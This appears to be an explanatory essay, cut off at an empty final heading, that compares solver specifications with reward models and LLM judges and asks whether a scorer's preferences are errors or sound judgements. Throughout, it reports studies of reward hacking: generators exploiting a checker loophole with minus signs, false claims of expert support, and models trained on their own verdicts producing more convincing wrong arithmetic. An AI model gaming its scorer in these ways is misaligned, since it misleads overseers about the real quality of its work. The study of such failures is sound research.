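# Whether a learned reward model's strengths can be separated from its errors

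## A solver that can be checked and a scorer that cannot

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a numerical score to a piece of text. Developers use these scores to train language models. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. An LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) prompted or trained to grade and compare answers, can do the same job. Here, *scorer* means either one. A model trained against a scorer picks up whatever habits raise its score, and it is often unclear whether the scorer has rewarded something good or made a mistake. Many tasks have no answer key that would settle the question.

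The same question does have an answer for an older kind of software, programs that solve puzzles and planning problems.

### Solvers and their specifications

A *solver* is a fixed program that takes a problem and returns an answer. The most studied kind, the SAT solver, takes a formula whose variables can be true or false and searches for values that make the formula true. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* (2026), part of the rules of a recurring contest for these programs, allows three answers: satisfiable, unsatisfiable and unknown. Scheduling solvers work similarly. The user lists the unknowns (such as each job's start time), the values they may take and the constraints on them, and the solver searches for values that satisfy the constraints.

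These programs are easy to judge because they have a *specification*, a statement of correct output that someone can apply without relying on the solver. For a workshop schedule, it might consist of three rules: every job runs once, no machine runs two jobs at the same time, and all work ends by closing time.

The user can still write the same problem down in many ways, called encodings, and some can take far longer to solve than others. *A comparison of encodings for cardinality constraints in a SAT solver* (2018) reports cases where a small change in the size of the formula changed the solving effort by orders of magnitude, and others where doubling the size made almost no difference. *DateSAT* (2026) timed several encodings of the same calendar problems on one solver and found that none was best overall.

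A solver's *performance profile* is how well it does on different inputs when its answers are correct. Profiles differ between solvers. In the main track of *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025), neither the leader on satisfiable formulas nor the leader on unsatisfiable formulas was in the top three on the other kind.

### Fair tuning and gaming

Take a workshop with twelve jobs, three identical machines and a closing time. All the numbers in this table are invented.

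| Encoding | Recorded time | Answer | Result of an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute grid: a yes/no variable for every job, machine and minute | 40 s | a schedule | valid |
| Start times: one whole number per job, with job 1 fixed to machine 1 | 2 s | a schedule | valid |
| Merged rule: the same constraints packed into one compound rule | 0.1 s | "no schedule exists" | wrong, since valid schedules exist |
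| Helper process: an encoding that makes the solver start a second program | 0.5 s | a schedule | valid, but the work took 60 s |

Moving from the minute grid to start times is fair tuning. It takes advantage of how well the solver happens to handle whole numbers, and it stops the solver from trying the same schedule three times with the machines relabelled. The workshop loses nothing and gets a valid schedule 38 seconds sooner.

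The merged rule triggers a bug, which makes it a *correctness flaw*, an input on which the solver returns a wrong answer. Suppose that a *generator*, a model trained to produce outputs that a solver or scorer handles or rates well, writes the encodings and is rewarded only for short running times. It would settle on the merged rule because 0.1 is less than 2, and that would be gaming. The helper process is a *measurement flaw*, an input on which the performance is recorded wrongly although the answer may be right. Here the timer missed the second program. Tuning towards the helper process is also gaming, even though all the resulting schedules are fine.

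Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, reports that clasp, a widely used solver for problems written as logical rules, answered "unsatisfiable" for a program with two solutions because one of its simplification steps mishandled a particular form of rule. On a related optimisation problem, clasp reported the wrong optimum, but found the correct one when it translated the rules differently. Whether its answer was right therefore depended on the form of the input, much as running time does. Philipp also found a measurement flaw. A checking program had returned the code for failure after rejecting a bad proof, but two early readings suggested success because the test script read the code at the wrong point in a chain of commands.

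Keeping the fair choices and dropping the unfair ones requires checking correctness before comparing speed. In *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency*, Michailidis, Tsouros and colleagues (2026) had an LLM rewrite the encodings of eight standard problems. For each rewrite, they inserted its answer into the user's original encoding and checked whether the original constraints still held. They compared running times only among rewrites that passed on every training instance. The rewrites they selected gave large speed-ups on instances that the search had not seen. This check would have rejected an encoding like the merged rule before its running time of 0.1 seconds was considered.

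The order matters because pressure for speed sometimes reduces correctness. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked three LLMs to write solving programs for 100 problems, once with a prompt that asked for correctness and once with a prompt that also suggested ways to go faster. The median speed-up was between 3% and 12%. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote programs around Google's OR-Tools solver, the speed prompt raised the share of instances with a well-formed answer from 52.3% to 53.8%, but the share with a correct answer fell from 43.9% to 36.5%. The other two LLMs' results hardly changed in that setting, so the speed prompt doesn't always have this effect. Wang and colleagues could see the drop because a reference program verified every answer, whereas counting well-formed answers alone would have shown a small improvement.

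The encoding can also be at fault when the solver works perfectly. A streamliner is an extra constraint that limits the search to a promising part of the search space, for example by requiring a symmetrical solution. Voboril, Peruvemba Ramaswamy and Szeider (2024), in *Generating Streamlining Constraints with Large Language Models*, cut solving times by up to 99% with streamliners that LLMs proposed. Any solution to the narrowed problem also solves the full problem, so it is fair to use. But the narrowed problem may have no solutions even when the full problem does, so an "unsatisfiable" result for the first doesn't show that the second is unsatisfiable.

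### Certificates

Anyone can check a solver's schedule by comparing it with the specification. If the solver wrongly reports that no schedule exists, there is nothing to compare, and the error could go unnoticed for years. The SAT community addresses this problem with certificates, which are logs of reasoning steps that a much simpler program can check.

Philipp gives an example with two variables and four clauses, where a clause is a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold:

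1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

A two-step certificate proves that no values satisfy all four clauses. The first step derives from clauses 1 and 2 that x must be true. The checker confirms this by assuming x is false, in which case clause 1 forces y to be true and clause 2 fails. The second step derives a contradiction from the first result and clauses 3 and 4. Since x is true, clause 3 forces y to be true, and clause 4 fails. In this format, called LRAT, each step lists the earlier clauses it needs, so the checker never has to search and can be small enough for researchers to prove it correct.

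In the workshop example, checking the certificate now catches the merged rule. A valid schedule exists, so any certificate the solver writes for "no schedule exists" must contain a bad step. Under the SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, a wrong answer or a wrong certificate means disqualification. That rule lets the organisers be relaxed about tuning, and the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* include separate awards for solvers that AI systems have tuned or written.

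A certificate shows only that the problem, as the solver read it, has no solution. Philipp found that a new solver, Sundance, ignored some commands in its input and then produced a valid proof about a different problem. Checkers have bugs too. One accepted a "proof" that a formula has no solution, although setting a single variable to true solves it. Many solvers also produce no certificates. *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), a results page from the related Pseudo-Boolean Competition, warns that an "unsatisfiable" answer in that contest is "not reliable", because the organisers check only whether another solver found a solution.

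An error that nobody detects is still an error, because the specification determines whether a schedule exists, regardless of what the solver reports or whether anyone can check.

### How a scorer learns to score

To build a reward model, developers collect many comparisons, in each of which a human rater, or sometimes another model, sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. They then train a network, usually a language model with an extra output that produces a single number, to give preferred responses higher numbers than rejected ones.

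The standard link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls the default for this purpose. If the reward model r gives response y₁ to prompt x the score r(x, y₁), and likewise for y₂, the probability that a rater prefers y₁ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

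Suppose two responses score 7.4 and 6.1. The difference is 1.3, so the formula gives the first a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.3), or about 0.79, of being preferred. Equal scores would give 0.5. Training minimises a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater preferred the first response, the penalty is about 0.24, and training pushes the scores further apart. If the rater preferred the second, the penalty is about 1.54, and training pushes the scores towards each other with more force than it would have used to separate them.

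The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 107.4 and 106.1 would give the same 0.79, so a score of 7.4 means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that developers should test a reward model on comparisons it was not trained on and on the behaviour of the models trained with it, and should not treat the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

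The formula also assumes, among other things, that people's preferences are never circular, that one number captures them, and that it makes no difference who the rater is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that these assumptions often fail in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that preference labels are not ground truth in the way that the answers in a mathematical dataset are, because reasonable raters disagree and a rater may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer.

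An LLM judge needs no such training, though it can have some. In the simplest set-up, a developer gives an existing language model the prompt, one or two responses and some instructions (sometimes a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria), and the model grades the response or picks the better one. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) tried both kinds of scorer on pairs of websites. It describes the usual trade-off, in which an off-the-shelf judge saves the cost of training, while a reward model with enough data from the task can be more accurate and cheaper to run. Its judge saw every pair twice, with the sides swapped, because LLM judges are known to favour one position. Swapping reveals an error if the verdict changes, but a judge can also give the same wrong verdict both times.

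### Training on the score

Developers can use a scorer to train a generator by reinforcement learning. One common method, GRPO, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their scores, as *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes. If four responses score 5.0, 5.5, 6.1 and 7.4, the average is 6.0. Training makes the 7.4 response more likely, leaves the 6.1 response about as likely as before, and makes the other two less likely. Over thousands of prompts, any trait that tends to go with above-average scores becomes more common in the generator's writing, whatever the reason for those scores.

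A generator can raise its score without making the improvement that the score was meant to measure, which is called *reward hacking*. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes an early form from before learned reward models, when researchers trained text generators on the number of words their output shared with a reference text. Some of the generators learned to produce high-scoring text that was not fluent. Picking the merged rule for its 0.1 seconds is the same kind of failure.

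The comparison with solvers gets harder here because a scorer returns only one number. A solver returns an answer and someone measures its running time separately, so the workshop manager can discard wrong answers before looking at the times. The scorer's number is both its answer to how good the response is and the measure of performance that the generator tries to raise.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one generator starts opening its replies with a direct answer to the question, and its average score rises from 6.1 to 7.4. Another starts ending its replies with the claim that experts have confirmed them, whether or not that is true, and its average score also rises from 6.1 to 7.4. Most readers would compare the direct answer to the start-time encoding and the claim about experts to the merged rule. They would be relying on their own idea of a good reply, because the scores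 are identical.

Some of the vocabulary for solvers also applies to scorers. If a logging script writes 74 where the reward model produced 7.4, running the model again exposes the measurement flaw. Where an answer key exists, as for much of school mathematics, a correctness flaw is also easy to define as a high score for a wrong answer. But Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, note that LLM judges serve as rewards precisely where no answer key exists. Developers then tend to check one scorer with another. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* trained its generators on the scores of smaller judges and tested them with a larger LLM as grader. The larger grader may well be better, but its verdict is still the same kind of score.

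An *exploitable preference* is a regularity in a scorer's scores that a generator can use to raise its own score. Under a solver's specification, a generator may fairly use the solver's quick handling of whole numbers, but not its mishandling of a compound rule. People disagree about whether exploitable preferences can be divided in the same way. Some count all of them as errors, while others count some as sound judgements of quality. Because the scorer has no specification, the second view needs another basis for calling an exploitable preference a strength rather than a mistake.

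## Two views of what a scorer prefers, and why its scores cannot decide between them

On the *error view*, all exploitable preferences are errors, while on the *judged-quality view*, some are sound. Both views are reconstructed from claims that researchers have argued for, but no researcher named below defends either view in this general form.

### Every exploitable preference as an error

The error view starts by splitting a score in two. Let u(x, y) stand for the true utility of response y to prompt x, that is, how good the response really is. The scorer's number r(x, y) then equals the utility plus an error e(x, y):

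$$r(x,y) = u(x,y) + e(x,y)$$

A positive error means the scorer overrates the response. A generator that searches for high scores will find responses with high utility, large positive errors, or both, and the score alone doesn't distinguish them.

How much harm this does depends on how the errors are distributed. In the invented example below, true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and errors are independent of quality. "Small errors everywhere" means the errors follow the same bell curve. "Rare large errors" means the scorer overrates one response in a thousand by 10 points and scores the others exactly right. The search keeps the response with the highest score, and the figures are approximate averages over many searches.

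| Type of error | Responses searched | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small errors everywhere | 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Small errors everywhere | 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Rare large errors | 100 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Rare large errors | 10,000 | 11.5 | 1.5 |

If every score has a small error, a longer search still finds better responses, even though half of the winner's score is error. When errors are rare but large, a search through 10,000 responses finds about ten overrated ones and keeps the best of those, so the score more than triples while the quality drops.

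A defender of the error view can admit that a scorer is right most of the time. For example, a preference for direct answers is a rule of thumb that suits most questions but fails on a few, such as those with a false premise. A generator trained on that preference learns to answer every question directly, because the scorer rewards directness even where it does no good. On this view, the mistake lies in the rule as a whole.

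*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) makes the worry precise by comparing a true reward function with a proxy, the function that a developer actually optimises. The pair is *hackable* if the two functions rank some two policies, or ways of behaving, in opposite orders. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, the pair is not hackable. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much to the owner.

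Skalse and colleagues then prove that conflict is almost unavoidable once policies can involve chance. In the simplest version of the proof, suppose that a proxy and a true reward never conflict, and that neither gives every policy the same value. Some policy is then best on both, and some policy is worst on both. A robot could toss a weighted coin at the start to decide which of the two to follow. On each measure, any third policy has the same value as one of these mixtures. Suppose it matches the mixture with a 40% chance of the best policy on the proxy, but the one with a 60% chance on the true reward. Then the 50% mixture beats the third policy on the proxy and loses to it on the true reward, which is a conflict. To avoid this, each policy must match the same mixture on both measures, so both must rank all policies identically.

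No reward model trained on a limited set of comparisons will rank everything correctly. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". They also call their definition arguably too strict, and point out that a hackable proxy doesn't have to lead to hacking. They describe an earlier experiment in which Pan and colleagues built imperfect proxies by hand and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem also establishes less than the error view claims. It shows only that a learned scorer ranks something wrongly, so the scorer could still get many preferences right.

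The danger also depends on how much the system searches. If it consults a scorer while planning and picks whatever would score highest, it is in effect searching for plans the scorer overrates, whatever its developers wanted. The search is less direct in reinforcement learning, since a generator can learn to give direct answers without containing any model of the scorer. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) still treats training as risky. It argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model that supplies its training signal than one whose output has little bearing on the training goal, and that the likelihood also depends on the system's ability and computing resources.

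### Some preferences as judgements of quality

Developers train reward models because they can't write down what makes a response good. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) treat each response as having an unobserved quality, which the reward model estimates from people's comparisons. They point out that comparing two responses is often much easier than writing an ideal one. A generator trained on the comparisons might therefore learn to write better than the raters could. Lambert's book with the same main title likewise describes human preferences as what developers are trying to model.

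In the survey's running example, someone asks who the South African president is. One language model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that this was true as of its last update, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater prefers the second reply. A reward model trained on many such comparisons could learn to favour up-to-date facts and honest warnings that an answer may be out of date, and a generator that followed those preferences would improve.

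Training changes a generator only through differences in score. If training makes the generator more accurate or clearer, it does so through regularities in the scores, which are exploitable preferences by definition. Anyone who thinks that training on a scorer has improved a model, and not just by accident, must therefore accept that some exploitable preferences lead to better outputs.

Supporters of the error view can reply that even those preferences fail in some cases. But so does an experienced editor's preference for short sentences, since some long sentences are better. If one failure makes a preference an error, then nearly all human expertise counts as error, and the word no longer draws the distinction that made the comparison with solvers useful, between a preference for direct answers and a preference for replies that falsely claim expert confirmation.

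A second definition of reward hacking leaves room for sound preferences. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, the policy before optimisation. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy had. If the robot that earns its reward only in the attic used to do nothing on most days and now cleans the attic daily, it has improved, so this isn't hacking. If it used to clean two rooms on most days and now cleans only the attic, it has hacked its reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

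Common practice also sits between the two views. Liu and colleagues warn that a generator may exploit a reward model's weaknesses instead of genuinely improving, and they describe the usual precaution, which is to maximise

$$\text{average score} - \tau \times D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{generator} \,\|\, \text{reference model})$$

Here D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the generator's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, typically the same model before reinforcement learning. The number τ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. Someone who trusted all of the scorer's preferences would set τ to zero, and someone who thought they were all errors would have no reason to train on it. But the penalty doesn't separate good preferences from errors, because it is the same for a shift towards direct answers as for an equally large shift towards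 false claims about experts.

### Error compared with what

The equation r = u + e cannot identify a reward model's errors on its own, because only the score r is known. Any proposed true utility u satisfies the equation if the error e is whatever remains.

Suppose a scorer gives a reply 6.1, then gives it 7.4 when a false claim that experts have confirmed it is added. If the utility u is the approval of raters who read quickly, and they like the claim exactly as much as the scorer does, the error is 0. If u is instead the approval of the same raters after they have looked for the experts and found none, and they give the claim no credit, the reply's utility is 6.1 and the error is 1.3. The scorer gives the reply 7.4 in both cases, so the difference in error comes entirely from how utility is defined.

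The formal definitions don't identify the true reward either. Skalse and colleagues' definition treats the two reward functions identically, so a hackable pair remains hackable if they are swapped. The theorem shows that the two conflict, but a person has to specify which one is the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* treats them differently, but it takes the true reward as given.

Judging that a scorer has made an error therefore requires an *external standard*, which is anything other than the scorer's own scores that someone uses to decide whether those scores are right or wrong. The standard could be an answer key, a panel of raters, a developer's written instructions, or what happens to users who follow the advice. These standards can conflict. For a solver, the standard was the specification, which everyone accepted before the solver ran.

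A scorer's errors are much easier to identify when researchers control the standard, as Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) did in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* They trained models on mathematics problems with a checker altered to accept any negative number as well as the correct answer, and some models learned to put a minus sign in front of their results. To identify the hacked responses, the researchers ran the models' responses through the unaltered checker and counted those that had passed only because of the loophole. The paper also lists text style and answer length among the spurious features that a reward model can learn to reward. However, no unaltered checker exists for style, and the paper describes the true reward as often unavailable. Calling a preference for style an error therefore rests on a judgement about what people ought to value rather than on a test.

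### Inferring what someone wants from what they do

A theorem about people suggests that data alone can't make up for the missing standard, and that a researcher could study the scores of millions of responses without being able to work out which part of the pattern reflects quality and which part reflects quirks of the judge.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who wants to learn a person's goals by watching the person act. This task is known as inverse reinforcement learning. The difficulty is that people make systematic mistakes, so their actions reflect both their goals and their biases. The model has three parts:

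- The policy π lists what the person does in every situation.
- The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how well it serves the person's goals.
- The planner p turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases.

A planner p and a reward function R are *compatible* with the policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that this way of planning, applied to these goals, would produce exactly the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so more observation can't help.

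By Theorem 1, for any policy π and any reward function there is a planner that makes them compatible. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. A man who eats porridge every morning might love it and plan well, or he might hate it and have a planner that makes him eat it regardless, and his behaviour would be the same in both cases.

Guessing the wrong reward function can lead to large regret, the shortfall from the best achievable outcome. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result showing that, whatever an agent does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. The observer can't exclude that reward function, because the person's behaviour rules out none.

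The natural response is Occam's razor. Explanations like the porridge-hater's look contrived, so the observer could prefer the simplest compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They then construct three compatible pairs that are absurd as accounts of a person but very simple to build:

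1. The reward function is zero everywhere, and the planner returns π regardless. The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
2. The reward function gives 1 to whatever action π prescribes and 0 to every other action, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The person wants to do exactly what they do and is perfectly rational.
3. The reward function gives −1 to whatever π prescribes and 0 to every other action, and the planner picks the action with the *lowest* immediate reward. The person wants to avoid everything they do and gets every choice wrong.

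Simplicity favours the three absurd pairs because they are about as simple as any compatible pair can be. Suppose the shortest program for the policy is a million bits long. Any compatible pair yields the policy in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward function, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than a million bits. Each absurd pair needs only the policy's program and a few short instructions, perhaps a hundred bits more.

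We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from the exact opposite of those goals. Starting from the planner and reward function that people would consider a reasonable account of someone's biases and goals, we can reverse the reward function and make the planner treat every reward function as its opposite. The two changes cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program is barely longer.

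Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the reasonable pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate and why the effect is weaker for wine. They offer this as an informal conjecture, and it is the weakest step in their argument. Perhaps a person's behaviour really does come from goals and biases much as we describe them, and the shortest program for the behaviour uses them to produce it. The absurd pairs, which are built from the policy, would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one. A similar argument could also be made against physics, since any history of the universe is compatible with "no laws, only a complete list of events", yet physicists successfully rely on a preference for simplicity.

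Neither objection rules out the reversed pair. It differs from the reasonable pair by a couple of minus signs, and which of the two has the shorter program can depend on the programming language. Physicists also want laws that predict events they haven't seen, but here the observer can already predict everything the person will do, and every compatible pair gives the same predictions.

### From a person's choices to a judge's scores

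Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about people's choices, so applying their result to reward models and LLM judges is an inference, though a short one. A standard of quality replaces the reward function, the judge's complete set of scores replaces the policy, and a *reporting rule*, which turns quality into scores, replaces the planner. For any standard of quality, some reporting rule then yields exactly the observed scores.

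The table shows three responses to the question of whether a used car is worth its price. The scores are invented.

| Response | Score | Quality if the scores are all quality | Quality if the scores are all artefact | Quality if both are reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly and gives a reason | 7.4 | 7.4 | 0 | −7.4 |
| Answers directly without a reason | 6.1 | 6.1 | 0 | −6.1 |
| Discusses cars in general | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | −5.0 |
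| *Reporting rule* | | Report the quality unchanged | Give 7.4, 6.1 or 5.0 for features of the text, whatever the quality | Report the quality with its sign flipped |

In terms of r = u + e, the all-quality reading has no errors. The all-artefact reading has errors of 7.4, 6.1 and 5.0, and the reversed reading has errors of 14.8, 12.2 and 10.0. In all three, u and e add up to the same scores, so scoring a million more responses would not favour any reading over the others.

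People rightly reject the reversed reading because they already think a direct answer with a reason is better than a general discussion of cars, an opinion they didn't get from the scores. The scores also can't decide between the more plausible readings that the table leaves out. Someone who holds the judged-quality view might say the top response should score 6.9 and gets another 0.5 for its confident tone, while someone else might attribute its whole advantage to tone.

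In one respect, the problem is worse for judges than for people. Discovering what a person really wants would settle the question that Armstrong and Mindermann ask. But a researcher who discovered the one standard that a judge applies would still need to ask whether it was a good standard, because a judge could apply a bad one without error.

### Mistakes and dispositions

Saul Kripke describes a closely related problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has only added numbers smaller than 57 and now works out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she had always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. If so, she should have answered 5. All her past answers fit both operations.

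One reply is that she was already disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose she regularly forgets to carry a digit in long sums. If her dispositions determined which operation she meant, she would have meant the operation that gives those answers, and she would never have made a mistake. We can call the uncarried digit a mistake only if we already know that she meant addition.

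A judge that gives extra points for claims of expert support can also be described in two ways. It may be judging quality and making errors, or it may be correctly applying a standard that rewards such claims. Its dispositions, meaning the scores it would give to every possible response, fit both descriptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the person has a true reward function and show that behaviour doesn't reveal it. Kripke's sceptic goes further and doubts that there is any fact about what the person meant. Kripke also observes that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended. That works well for a calculator, whose designer meant it to add. The designer of a reward model meant it to give good responses high scores, but this intention doesn't settle whether a particular response is good.

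### What extra assumptions can settle

People can tell each other's goals from their mistakes, and they often agree on which are which. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what is rational or worth wanting that can't be learned from observation alone. An obvious response to their result is to give the observer some of these assumptions too.

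A few assumptions about quality help separate a reward model's strengths from its errors. If we assume that higher scores usually go to better responses, we can rule out that the scores are entirely artefact or that they are reversed. Showing a judge each pair in both orders assumes that quality doesn't depend on which response comes first, though this assumption doesn't settle which of two conflicting verdicts is wrong. If we assume that a false claim of expert support never improves a response, then the exploitable preference for such claims is an error.

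Given a reward function, Armstrong and Mindermann can draw something like the line between fair tuning and gaming. They contrast informative advertisements with manipulative ones. An advertiser who looks only at sales might conclude that people love whatever the manipulative advertisement sold them. A reward function for the customer makes the difference measurable, because manipulation leads people to make choices that serve their own goals badly. Without one, the purchase is consistent both with the customer having been manipulated and with her having got what she wanted. The measure has no neutral starting point, however, so failing to make someone perfectly rational also counts as overriding their goals.

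Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for how much an algorithm can learn from a few assumptions. In the optimistic one, developers label a handful of examples as preferences or biases, and the algorithm generalises from them correctly. The labels also help it learn from other sources, such as psychology papers. An algorithm that can't yet tell a sincere description from a lie or a metaphor can treat these papers only as more human behaviour, but once it has a rough idea of what a preference is, it can start to learn from what they say.

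In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too tangled for a few labels to separate. Armstrong argues that anchoring, the bias in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, is formally very similar to a taste, and may have more in common with liking chocolate than with hindsight bias. An algorithm would then distinguish preferences from biases correctly near the labelled examples but make mistakes further away. More labels would only slightly extend the range in which it is correct, and making it more intelligent wouldn't help, because the two categories aren't well separated.

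Labelling false claims of expert support as errors doesn't settle whether it is also an error to score a response higher for *true* claims of expert support, a confident tone or a reassuring opening sentence. One developer may see these features as versions of the labelled error, while another sees them as good writing. A developer's assumptions can settle such cases, but two developers with different assumptions will sort the same scores differently, and the scores can't show which of them is right.

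Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggests making fewer assumptions by comparing two kinds of evidence from the same person: what they do and what they approve of. If the person's underlying preferences stay the same, any difference between the two must come from bias. A developer could try something similar by asking an LLM judge for a quick verdict and then for another after a fact-check. Where the verdicts differ, the judge's method affects the result. Preferring the checked verdict is still an assumption, though few people would object to it. A bias that affects both verdicts equally would go unnoticed.

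### Evidence beyond the scores

Another reply is that researchers have more than a judge's scores to go on. For a reward model, they may also have the comparisons it learned from. Suppose the model rewards false claims about experts. The scores alone don't show whether the raters liked such claims, but the comparisons can. If the raters rejected them, the model failed to learn what the raters wanted; otherwise, it may have learned the raters' preferences correctly, and the question is whether those preferences were sound. Telling these cases apart is progress, particularly for developers who want to know whether better data would help.

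But the comparisons are as ambiguous as the scores. The rater who preferred the reply about Cyril Ramaphosa may have valued the correct name, the warning that it might be out of date, the complete sentences or all of these. The comparisons also cover few of the responses a generator will eventually produce. An off-the-shelf LLM judge may have no such record of comparisons, since its preferences come from its general training.

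Researchers can also measure how much effort the generator needs to obtain the reward. Wang, Joshi and colleagues reasoned that exploiting a loophole is usually easier than doing the task. They cut the generator's written reasoning short at various points, made it answer immediately and recorded how early it could obtain the reward. In mathematics, this detected hidden hacking over 65% better than having a large language model read the reasoning. The method uses the generator's effort before training as its baseline, on the assumption that it wasn't hacking then. Low effort is weaker evidence about style, because opening with a direct answer and making a false claim about experts both take little effort.

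The most promising extra evidence is inside the scorer. A follow-up post, also called *Learning human preferences*, distinguishes knowing an agent's inputs and outputs from knowing its internal mechanism. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difference with a poker game. Alice holds a very strong hand that Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet. Two opposite goals could explain her call. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that she will.

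Reading Alice's program could show which view is right. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the variable named "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. The parts of a human brain or a neural network have no such labels, so researchers have to work out what each part represents.

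Suppose researchers find a component of a reward model that responds to phrases such as "experts agree", and when they switch it off, the score falls from 7.4 back to 6.1. They now know why the score rose, which they could not have learned from scores alone, and they can rule out the possibility that the model had checked the claim. They might also find that another part of the network marks the claim as false but doesn't affect the score. Most people would then call the extra 1.3 points an error, because they think a false claim deserves no credit. If the component responded to a polite greeting instead, the researchers would understand the mechanism equally well but could still disagree about whether to switch it off.

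## Wrong answers that a judge accepts

Some verdicts are wrong regardless of one's preferences about tone or politeness. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) shows an LLM judge accepting a model's wrong answer to a school arithmetic problem. The answer reads smoothly until the last line, where the model adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

A specification exists here, as it does for the workshop schedule, but the judge couldn't see it. Other judges are given the correct answer and still accept a wrong one. Supporters of either view would call these verdicts errors, so the cases show how a generator exploits a scorer when the right score is undisputed.

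### A model trained on its own verdicts

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, let language models learn from their own judgements. The work is a single-author preprint, so its exact figures deserve some caution. Zhou used models from the Qwen3 family and GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with whole-number answers. In the main experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters was both generator and judge. Each round of training had three steps:

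1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems.
2. The same model judged every answer without seeing the correct one.
3. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same problem, and trained the model to favour the accepted ones.

Zhou then tested the model on 1,319 other problems by comparing its final number for each with the one in the dataset. The results of this check were not given to the judge or used in training. Averaged over three runs, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94. The share of correct answers began at 0.21 and ended at 0.20.

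One model both generated and judged the answers, so training might have made the judge more lenient. To test this, Zhou had the original judge assess the trained generator's wrong answers on 128 of the problems. It accepted 89% of them, compared with 65% of the wrong answers from before training, so the mistakes had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average than before and no more elaborate, with tidy working and bad arithmetic.

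In a second control, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy barely changed. This suggests that the cause was the judge's verdicts rather than the training method. A similar control in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* gave a more mixed result. A generator with 1.5 billion parameters gained about 5 points from training on true answers, whereas training on the judge's verdicts had left its accuracy flat. A generator a third of that size made no detectable gain from either, so its flat accuracy can't be attributed to the judge.

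### How large the gap can get

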